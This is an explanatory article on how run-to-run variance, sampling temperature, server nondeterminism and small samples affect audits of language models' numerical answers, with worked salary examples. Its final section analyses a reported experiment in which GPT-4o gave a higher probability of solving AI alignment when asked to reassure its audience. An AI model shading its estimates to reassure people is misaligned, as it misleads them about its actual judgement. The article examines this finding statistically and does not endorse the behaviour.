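# Run-to-run variance and small samples in audits of language models' numerical judgements

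## What an audit of numerical answers measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer with a number: a salary to ask for, the probability of an election result, a mark for an essay. An audit of numerical answers puts the same question to a model several times, usually in two versions that differ in one detail, and compares the averages. Most such audits look for unequal treatment, for instance whether a woman gets lower salary advice than a man with the same record. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the call-backs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) retells this history. A language model's answer often changes when the identical question is repeated, so any gap between two averages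 includes some variation unrelated to the detail under test, and much of the work of an audit is estimating the size of that variation.

### Ten salaries

In an invented audit small enough to check by hand, an auditor asks a model what starting salary a candidate for a marketing manager's job should request. The candidate is called Laura Bennett in one version of the question and Daniel Bennett in the other, and the two versions are otherwise identical. The auditor submits each version five times, in a new conversation each time.

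| Candidate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | $125,000 | $115,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 | $115,000 | $120,000 |
| Daniel | $123,000 | $130,000 | $116,000 | $124,000 | $122,000 | $123,000 |

A *run* is one fresh, independent submission of a prompt, and an *arm* is one version of the prompt. The two versions are *matched prompts* because they differ only in the name.

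The *standard deviation* describes how much single answers vary around their mean. Laura's five answers differ from their mean by 5, −5, 0, 5 and −5 thousand dollars. The squares of these differences add up to 100. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 25, and the square root of 25 is 5, or $5,000. Daniel's answers happen to have the same standard deviation. Because the prompt was the same for every run within an arm, this is the *run-to-run standard deviation*. The answers vary between runs because models generate text partly by chance.

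The *standard error* measures the precision of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $5,000 / √5, or about $2,236. With 500 runs per arm, the standard deviation would stay near $5,000, but the standard error would drop to about $224. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, gives the example of 36 people with a mean blood sugar of 106 mg/dL, a standard deviation of 30 and a standard error of 5. Most of these people fall between 46 and 166, while the population's mean probably lies between 96 and 116. Habibzadeh adds that many authors report the standard error to make their data look less variable than they are.

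Readers of audits can also overestimate uncertainty. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), which tested previous-generation models such as Mixtral 8x22B, collected 30 salary suggestions per persona and plotted the means with standard deviations as error bars. A reader who mistakes these bars for standard errors overstates the uncertainty of the means by a factor of √30, or about 5.5.

Daniel's mean is $3,000 above Laura's. The standard error of that difference combines those of the two arms, √(2,236² + 2,236²), which is about $3,162, slightly larger than the difference itself. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a real audit of this kind with 6,000 queries. They found that men got salary recommendations $2,408 higher than women with identical qualifications, with a standard error of $159, about a fifteenth of the gap.

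### Two things called bias

Laboratories and AI auditors use the word "bias" for different quantities. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in a forensic-science lexicon on the US standards agency's website, defines the laboratory sense by comparing the mean of several measurements, made under identical conditions, with a known true value. True values often can't be determined, so in practice an accepted reference value replaces them, according to ISS's *bias*, the corresponding entry from Serbia's standards institute. This laboratory sense is *bias against a reference*.

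Standards for AI define bias differently. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) presents the definition as a "systematic difference in treatment" of certain people, groups or objects compared with others. This definition does not involve a true value. When an auditor compares matched prompts, the average difference between the answers is called a *disparity*.

Whether an auditor can measure error as well as disparity depends on the question. An auditor can measure both for a forecast once the event has happened, and for an essay score if trained markers' scores can serve as the reference. Nobody knows the correct salary for Laura to request, so an auditor can measure only disparity in her case.

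A model that advises everyone to ask for $20,000 less than the job pays has a large bias relative to that pay but no disparity. If the model advises Laura to ask for $3,000 less than Daniel, that disparity alone doesn't show whether her figure is too low or his is too high. Using disparity as a measure also assumes that the two answers should be equal, which the data cannot establish. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption for the Bennetts, but in medicine a patient's sex can be relevant to the right answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) caution that it is sometimes appropriate for a model to rely on demographic facts.

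### The error identity and the noise audit

Where a reference exists, there is an exact relation between how far off the answers are and how much they scatter:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the question had been a different one, what the last person in the job earned, and the payroll record shows $117,000. Take Laura's five numbers as the model's answers, in thousands:

- Mean squared error: (8² + 2² + 3² + 8² + 2²) / 5 = 29
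- Bias² + variance: (120 − 117)² + 100 / 5 = 9 + 20 = 29

The variance here divides by five, the number of answers, because the identity would not be exact with the four used for the standard deviation above. The identity holds because each error is the answer's difference from the mean plus the mean's difference from the truth, and the differences from the mean add up to zero. Averaging many runs shrinks the variance term of 20 toward zero but leaves the 9, which comes from the mean's difference from the truth.

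The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the equation was trivial but important, because it puts scatter on the same footing as bias as a source of error. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made that case about human judges in their 2021 book *Noise*. An earlier magazine article, also titled *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), had already raised the problem for credit appraisers, emergency physicians and insurance underwriters. The idea of a *noise audit* comes from this work: an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do interchangeable jobs, asks each for a number, and looks at how much the numbers vary. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10 percent, according to strategy+business'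 *How noisy is your company*. The book's figure for the insurance underwriters is about 55 percent, as Nesterak recounts in a question to Kahneman.

A noise audit does not need a correct answer. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams at a shooting arcade, one of which consistently shoots off target. If the bull's-eye is removed, the scatter of the shots is still visible, but their distance from the bull's-eye can't be measured. Similarly, an auditor who reruns a salary prompt can measure how much the answers vary, but not how far they are from a correct salary.

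The analogy with human judges is loose because rerunning a prompt on one model captures only occasion noise, whereas Kahneman cared chiefly about differences between people. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book's terms: level noise is a consistent difference between judges, pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle particular cases, and occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing states such as fatigue. Occasion noise is hard to observe in humans because they cannot completely forget their previous thoughts (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*), but a model starts afresh in each new conversation.

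Averaging reduces bias less than the number of runs suggests. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calculates that twelve judges whose biases are correlated at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges, although their average looks steadier. Asking one model twelve times is the extreme case, because any bias the model has is in all twelve answers.

### Where the variation comes from

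Runs are only one layer. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, separates the chance in generating text from the phrasing of the prompt, the model, and changes in the model's version or over time, and notes that each needs its own remedy. For an audit of numbers the layers are these:

- **Runs.** The same prompt, sent again.
- **Wording.** Different phrasings of the same request.
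- **Names or cases.** Laura could have been Emily or Susan, and the job could have been in nursing.
- **Model version.** A provider replaces one model with the next.
- **Date.** Providers can change the machinery around a model without changing its version name.

How much each source of variation contributes differs between tasks, and run-to-run variation may not be the largest. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles suggested writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. In one of the decision systems tested, the effects of the implied writer that held up across two rewriting models made up an estimated 1.6% of the variation in decisions on the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular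 paraphrase, the order of the answer options and noise in the system itself.

Names signal more than the attribute an auditor means to test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews work by Tonneau and colleagues, who sent 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cases also affects the result, even when a model gives the same answers on every run. Wang imagines two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with model A getting 50 right and model B 52. Another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5.

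*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay markers and found that scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Drift over time is the hardest layer of variation to notice because it looks like ordinary noise in data from a single period.

A simple model puts the layers in order:

answer = overall mean + effect of the arm + effect of the prompt + run noise

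In the invented audit, the overall mean is $121,500, and the means of the two arms are $1,500 below and above it. Daniel's highest answer, $130,000, is the overall mean plus $1,500 for his arm and $7,000 of run noise. The prompt's effect has no separate term because the auditor used only one wording, so the effect is the same in all ten answers and is already included in the overall mean. If the question had asked what salary the candidate "could expect", every answer might have been $10,000 lower, and the table would not show that the wording was the reason.

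The wording of a prompt affects a disparity less than it affects bias against a reference. Subtracting Laura's answer from Daniel's removes the overall mean and the effect of the prompt, leaving the difference between the arms plus run noise, which is why the prompts are matched. Measuring bias against a reference does not cancel the effect of wording, so a wording that raises all the answers also changes the measured bias. The cancellation in a disparity fails if a wording moves one arm more than the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and an audit with one wording cannot estimate it separately. With only one name per arm, an audit also cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular names.

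In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) applies a larger version of the model to simulated ratings of 120 written requests, with four wordings, three language models and five runs. Run noise accounts for 6.7% of the variance, and disagreement between language models about which requests are better accounts for 9.5%. With a single wording and language model, increasing the number of runs from one to five raises reliability from .74 to .78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four calls spread over two wordings and two language models raise it to .88. Kishore made up the percentages, but the arithmetic applies to any audit in which wordings and language models matter.

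Whether a layer of variation counts as error depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's guidance on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, which has larger margins of error. Likewise, testing the claim "this model, with this prompt, suggests less for Laura than for Daniel" requires only enough runs, while testing "language models suggest less for women" requires many names, wordings and models.

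### Four readings of a table of means

People tend to draw one of a few plausible conclusions from a table like the one above.

A small spread across repeated runs indicates low noise, but it does not rule out bias. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of price negotiations with models from 2023 and 2024, gave the models a satisfaction questionnaire five more times. It found standard deviations of around 0.02 points for GPT-4 and treated the answers as stable, although the means had moved from their original values. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, never changed its verdict when the input was repeated exactly, but changed 10.57% of verdicts when identity details changed. Those changes may not be due to identity itself, because changing identity details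 also changes the text, and exact repetition cannot show how the model would have reacted to some other, irrelevant edit.

A large spread in the answers does not by itself rule out a finding of bias. Laura's and Daniel's answers overlap almost entirely, and the $3,000 gap between them is small beside answers that vary by $5,000. But a large sample can detect small gaps. In the second study by Born and colleagues, with 80,000 queries, the gap between men and women was only 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model, and it was statistically significant in all four models. That significance depends heavily on whether the 80,000 queries amount to 80,000 independent observations.

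When matched prompts produce different average answers, the difference may come from the model's sensitivity to any change in wording, though many published audits treat it as bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers from the model DeepSeek-R1 changed. When they only paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% changed. However, these rates count changes in every direction, whereas a disparity is a shift in one direction. The same researchers did find a clear directional gender effect when models predicted occupations from biographies.

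Finally, finding no significant difference does not show that a model is fair. The invented audit's gap of $3,000, with a standard error of $3,162, is well within what chance produces. But a true gap of $6,000 is as far from the observed $3,000 as a true gap of zero, so the ten answers fit both equally well. A model that treats groups alike may also treat individuals inconsistently. On the complaints that Priest held back for the final test, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint in different styles got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time.

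## One prompt sent a thousand times: where the spread comes from

A language model's answers can differ between runs even when an auditor switches off every deliberate source of chance. Language models write text in *tokens*, pieces about the size of a short word, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance goes into choosing each one. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported a test of this in its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

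The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences came later. An auditor who recorded only the year of birth would have found a standard deviation of zero across the 1,000 runs. Variation in the text is therefore a poor guide to variation in a number the text contains.

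### Why a busy server changes the answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab traced varying answers to changes in *batch size*, the number of requests that a server processes together. Server software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches to keep the hardware busy, so the order of the additions behind one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The user cannot see or control this. A more common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many additions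 at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The lab found this explanation incomplete, because multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gave results that were identical to the last bit.

The researchers then replaced the operations concerned with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Removing the suspected cause made the effect disappear, which is much better evidence than the explanation alone. The replacements are slower. A test load on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, run by the developers of a widely used serving program. Over 50 trials, the normal mode gave between 1 and 18 different outputs, depending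 on the prompt and the settings, while the deterministic mode always gave one. Their version slowed the model by about 34% on average. An auditor who uses a company's hosted model usually can't turn on a deterministic mode.

Rounding errors are tiny, and they change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities:

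p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. If there are only two candidates, each with probability 0.5, raising one logit by 0.1 raises that token's probability to 0.525. If the token's probability starts at 0.99, the same change raises it only to 0.991.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these movements directly. They ran each test prompt 50 times in batches with varying numbers of other prompts, on three types of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei. Among the ten likeliest candidates for each token, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large movements occurred only in probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. They grew with the batch size and were about equally large on all four types. Fu and colleagues compared runs within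 each type, so their result doesn't show how much an answer changes when a provider moves a model from one type to another.

When one token changes, the model continues from the changed text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story in which the model picks "hotel" where it could have picked "spaceship". Most swaps change only the wording, but a few change the content of everything after them. In a salary answer, writing "at a large company" early on instead of "at a mid-sized company" could change the final figure by thousands of dollars.

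How often this happens differs between models. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each writing or advice prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature 0, this ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, or about five to seven distinct texts per prompt. For a small Llama model on a local machine, it was 0.09, or two to three texts. The local model handled one request at a time, so shared batches cannot explain its variation, and the cause is unclear. At temperature 0.7, the ratio was 0.99 for both models, so almost every run produced a new text.

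### Sampling on purpose

Above temperature 0, the software draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature, written T, enters the softmax formula as a divisor:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between the logits and shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. Dividing the logits by the temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling.

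Suppose that Laura Bennett's salary question has four possible answers and that the model writes the figure before "thousand" as a single token:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 | 0.45 | 0.587 | 1 |
| $120,000 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0 |
| $125,000 | 0.35 | 0.355 | 0 |
| $130,000 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Mean | $120,500 | $119,130 | $115,000 |
| Standard deviation | $5,454 | $5,069 | $0 |

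The calculations for temperature 1, in thousands of dollars, are:

- Mean: 0.45 × 115 + 0.10 × 120 + 0.35 × 125 + 0.10 × 130 = 120.5
- Variance: 0.45 × 5.5² + 0.10 × 0.5² + 0.35 × 4.5² + 0.10 × 9.5² = 29.75
- Standard deviation: √29.75 = 5.454

For temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.2025, 0.01, 0.1225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.345. Dividing each by 0.345 gives the second column, and the mean and standard deviation follow as before.

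Halving the temperature reduces the standard deviation by only 7%, because the two most likely answers are $10,000 apart and both remain likely. Lowering the temperature also shifts the mean, which is $5,500 lower at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

The effect on a disparity can be even larger. Suppose Daniel's probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.38, 0.10, 0.42 and 0.10. His mean is then $121,200, only $700 above Laura's. At temperature 0, however, the model always answers $125,000 for Daniel and $115,000 for Laura, a gap of $10,000 with no spread. If $115,000 had been the most likely answer for both, the gap at temperature 0 would have been zero, whatever the difference between the means. An audit at temperature 0 measures the gap between the most likely answers. An auditor who cares about what users receive should run the model at the temperature those users use.

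A second setting, *top-p*, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.75 and temperature 1, only $115,000 and $125,000 remain in Laura's case, with probabilities of 0.5625 and 0.4375. The mean is then $119,375 and the standard deviation is $4,961. The model never gives $120,000, although of the answers possible before the cut, it is the nearest to that mean.

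Many models write numbers one digit at a time, so the probability of a full number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. Laura's probabilities at temperature 1 could arise this way if the digit after the first 1 is 1 with probability 0.45, 2 with probability 0.45 and 3 with probability 0.10. The next digit is then always 5 after 11 and always 0 after 13, while after 12 it is 0 with probability 2/9 and 5 with probability 7/9. At temperature 0, this model has an exact tie at the second digit, so a rounding error can determine whether it answers $115,000 or $125,000. Temperature also acts on each digit separately, so at 0.5 the model would answer $115,000 in 49% of runs and $125,000 in 45%, compared with 59% and 36% in the table. The same temperature can therefore produce different spreads in two models that split numbers differently.

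Where a provider reveals token probabilities, an auditor can calculate the mean and standard deviation from a single run, as in the table. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a similar forecasting system, which weights all the model's candidate probabilities for an event by the logarithms of their token probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured a model's judgement of a text by the mean over all its candidate answers and by its single most likely answer. The mean agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons.

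The effect of temperature depends heavily on whether one looks at averages or at single answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Its average error stayed between 0.110 and 0.112 when it had the correct solution, but an average over so many answers can stay the same while individual marks move up and down. *Review Arcade* (2026) had models score scientific papers at temperature 1. The average error varied by only about 0.02 between runs, but for 40.5% of the papers at least one of three runs gave a different score, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart.

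Auditors cannot always choose the temperature. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a test of automatic grading, required a temperature of at least 1. When GPT-5-mini graded 23 students' homework five times, one student's total varied by 6.5 points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting. A low temperature, where available, improves agreement between runs, but Kishore points out that it does not reduce variation between wordings or between models.

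### Lumpy answers

Models' numerical answers often cluster on a few values, so a mean and standard deviation describe them less well than they would a bell-shaped distribution. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models thousands of questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100. The models favoured round numbers even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models turned phrases such as "unlikely" back into percentages. GPT-4o-mini produced 12 distinct values in 150 trials, and GPT-5.4-nano produced 10.

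These counts pool answers to different questions, so they show which numbers a model tends to use, not how much its answers to one repeated prompt vary. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested repeated prompts by putting questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations ten times per condition, with answers on five-point or seven-point scales. The typical model gave its most common answer in 63 to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

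Which numbers the answers cluster around depends on the task. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models with instruction tuning, the training that makes them follow requests, almost never choose a multiple of ten when simply asked to pick a number. It found no such avoidance in models without that training. An auditor therefore has to look at the answers to a particular prompt to know where they cluster.

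When a distribution has two peaks, its mean can be a number that the model rarely or never gives. The mean of Laura's four-answer distribution at temperature 1 is $120,500, which is not a possible answer, and the nearest possible answer appears in one run out of ten. Clustering also changes what a disparity means for the people affected. If a model only ever answers $115,000 or $125,000, a gap of $3,000 between the means of two arms is a difference of 30 percentage points in how often each arm gets the higher figure. Most people would get the same advice under either name, and a minority would get a figure $10,000 lower. A table of how often each answer occurred shows this, and it is short when there are few different answers.

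### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often determines the number they give. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score texts from 1 to 9 and used the probabilities of the score tokens to measure how much the score would vary. The standard deviation averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and about 0.3 when the model wrote a short explanation first. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning.

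The smaller figure is the spread that remains after one fixed piece of reasoning, because they used a single explanation for each text. A fresh run can produce different reasoning and end somewhere else. The two sources of spread add up as variances:

total variance = average variance within a line of reasoning + variance between the means of the lines of reasoning

Suppose half of the runs compare Laura with marketing managers nationwide and average $115,000, while the other half compare her with those in big cities and average $125,000. Within each half, the standard deviation is $2,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the variance is 4 within the halves and 25 between them, for a total of 29, so the overall standard deviation is about $5,400. Someone who looked only at the probabilities of the final number in one run would see a standard deviation of $2,000.

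*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) took partly finished reasoning and had the model complete it many times. The likely final answers shifted as the reasoning went on. Two pieces of reasoning that left the final answer about equally uncertain could still favour different answers. Reasoning can widen or narrow the total spread, depending on how much the lines of reasoning disagree, so an audit of a reasoning model needs complete fresh runs. These are often the only option anyway, because token probabilities are unavailable for most of the latest reasoning models.

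### Why the spread is not the model's uncertainty

A narrow spread is not reliable evidence that a model is confident in its answer. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), from the research group of the AI company Kensho, describes a prompt in which Tommy takes a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red, and the model has to complete the sentence with the colour. The chance of red is about 50.3%, but GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on "red". At temperature 1, there is a 97% chance that ten runs would all return "red", and an auditor could mistake that agreement for near-certainty that the marble is red.

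In Kensho's tests, errors did not cancel out over many versions of the prompt, because the models had stable preferences for certain colours and positions. Kensho notes that one lopsided answer would matter less if the errors had cancelled out. When "purple" came before "white" in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple whatever the numbers were. When "white" came first, it picked the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 cases. None of the six models in the original study was better calibrated than a baseline that assigned probabilities at random. Kensho later tested newer models on 10,000 fresh examples each. GPT-5.2 always picked the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always picked the first one mentioned.

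Models also fail to produce the right amount of variation when the prompt states it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) told models to make ten choices, each of which should be "1" with a given probability. At 15%, the number of 1s per run should range from about 0 to 5 over 1,000 runs, but the counts were much more tightly bunched in every model tested.

Asking the model for its confidence does not solve the problem either. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a confidence of 95.

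A wide spread is also a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. In the salary example, the standard deviation fell from $5,454 to zero when the auditor changed one setting, even though the logits stayed the same. Run-to-run spread depends on the model, its settings and the server.

### Models vary less than people

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have compared the two kinds of spread. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took a questionnaire completed by 263 Lithuanian employees and had 37 models answer it as 100 of those employees, based on profiles with details such as age, job and education. The typical model's answers to a question had a standard deviation about half that of the employees' answers (55% for questions about work performance and 47% for questions about work engagement).

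*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found median ratios of 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three datasets, but 0.99 in a fourth, on American political attitudes, so the narrowing is common but not universal. At the extreme, *Beyond Averages* (2026) replicated a consumer survey and found that most models either gave the same answer every time they were asked whether they would buy or reversed the pattern that people showed.

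These ratios compare different simulated people with different real people, not repeated runs of one prompt. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also measured repeated runs, by having models answer as the same 30 employees 20 times. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats, the median model scored 0.87 and the lowest 0.52. Average answers to a question differed by 0.05 points between two repeats, but by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English versions of the questionnaire. Real people are less consistent. In one dataset used by Ahn and colleagues, participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 39% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average answer was noise that changed between the two occasions.

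In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) offered an early explanation for the narrow spread. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rate the plausibility of each sentence 20 times and found far less variation than among human raters, even at a temperature of 1.5. They suggested that because models learn from texts by many authors, each answer may resemble an average of N people's ratings. If single ratings have a variance of σ², such an average would have a variance of σ²/N. On this view, if people's standard deviation were 1.5 and the model's 0.5, each answer would be equivalent to an average of nine people's ratings.

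Later evidence points at least partly to another explanation. In its marble tests, Kensho found that much of the collapse onto a single answer appeared after instruction tuning, which comes later than the training on texts by many authors. Ahn and colleagues describe a model whose spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure after further training on people's survey answers. The same model became worse at predicting how a given person would answer a given question, so a model's answers can vary by a realistic amount without matching the way people's answers differ.

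For an audit, the narrow spread matters most when researchers express a disparity in standard deviations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in the profiles and measured the effect in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average shift was 0.40 when they divided it by the variation of the shifts across the simulated employees, which many readers would call a small to medium effect, but 0.10 when they divided it by the standard deviation of the real employees' answers. The same problem would arise with salaries. If a model's answers vary by $5,000 and human career advisers' answers vary by $15,000, the same $3,000 loss to a candidate is 0.6 of the model's standard deviations but only 0.2 of the advisers'.

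## Eight answers per condition: what a few runs can show

In April 2025, a user of LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI risk, asked GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, for the probability that "AI alignment will be solved before 2040". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The user's post, *LLM Alignment Experiment* (2025), describes four versions of the prompt, which differed only in the audience they named: a researcher, a researcher the model was trying to reassure, a policy-maker, or a policy-maker the model was trying to reassure. Each version asked for written reasoning and then a probability between 0% and 100%. The user ran each version eight times in separate conversations, for a total of 32 runs.

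The author reports that reassurance raised the probability by nearly 30% for both researchers and policy-makers, and that the probabilities did not vary significantly between the two roles. The post gives no standard deviations, so readers cannot calculate how precise either result is. The "30%" could mean percentage points, which would raise 40% to 70%, or a relative increase, which would raise 40% to 52%. The calculations here assume percentage points.

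The author also writes that reassurance "artificially inflated" the estimate. The experiment can't show that, because it measures a disparity and has no correct answer to compare the estimate with.

### A gap of 30 points

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For the difference between two arms with n runs each, it is:

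difference ± t × s × √(2/n)

Here s is the *pooled standard deviation*, which combines the run-to-run standard deviations of the two arms. The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the auditor knew the true standard deviation, but t is larger because the auditor has to estimate that deviation from the same few answers. How much larger depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of runs minus the number of means estimated from them. Two arms of eight runs have 16 − 2 = 14 degrees of freedom, for which the table of multipliers from NIST (2015) gives 2.14.

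With eight runs per arm, √(2/8) is 0.5, so the interval extends 1.07 pooled standard deviations either side of the observed difference. The interval around a 30-point difference therefore excludes zero if the pooled standard deviation is below about 28 points.

GPT-4o's answers almost certainly met this condition. Numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, and the answers within each arm would have to be nearly that scattered for a 30-point gap to be compatible with no effect. Spreads in similar tasks are far smaller. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation averaged 4.1 percentage points per question and was below 10 on at least 94% of the questions. That system is newer and more structured than a single prompt to GPT-4o,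 so these figures are only a rough guide. But even with a standard deviation of 15, the interval for the reassurance effect would run from 14 to 46 points, which is too wide to pin down the effect's size but still makes its direction clear.

If the author meant a relative rise, the result is much less secure, because the 95% confidence interval for a 12-point gap excludes zero only if the standard deviation is below about 11 points.

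### No visible difference between roles

Suppose the standard deviation was 10 points and researchers and policy-makers got exactly the same average. The interval for the difference would run from −10.7 to 10.7, so the experiment could not exclude a gap of about 11 points in either direction. Few people would call the difference between a 40% and a 51% chance of solving alignment negligible. If the observed averages differed by 5 points, the interval would run from about −6 to 16. That result would not be significant either, but it would be compatible with a gap half as large as the reassurance effect.

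An auditor can get a more precise comparison from the same 32 answers by comparing all 16 for researchers with all 16 for policy-makers, since each role appears both with and without reassurance. If the standard deviation is 10 in all four arms, the interval extends only about 7 points on either side of the estimated difference. In this *factorial design*, every run helps to estimate both the effect of role and the effect of reassurance.

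The design is much weaker at showing whether reassurance has the same effect on both roles. This requires estimating the difference between two differences, and with the same standard deviation, the interval for that estimate extends about 14 points on either side. The true effects could therefore be, say, 22 and 36 points, even though the author reports "nearly 30" for each role.

To conclude that the role doesn't matter, an auditor would have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then show that the true gap is smaller, for example with an equivalence test.

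### From three runs to thirty

The table shows what an auditor can achieve with different numbers of runs. All figures are in run-to-run standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 10 points, multiplying them by 10 converts them to points.

| Runs per arm | 95% interval for a mean | 95% interval for the standard deviation | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 3.1 |
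| 5 | ± 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.0 |
| 8 | ± 0.84 | 0.66 to 2.04 | 1.5 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 1.3 |
| 30 | ± 0.37 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.74 |

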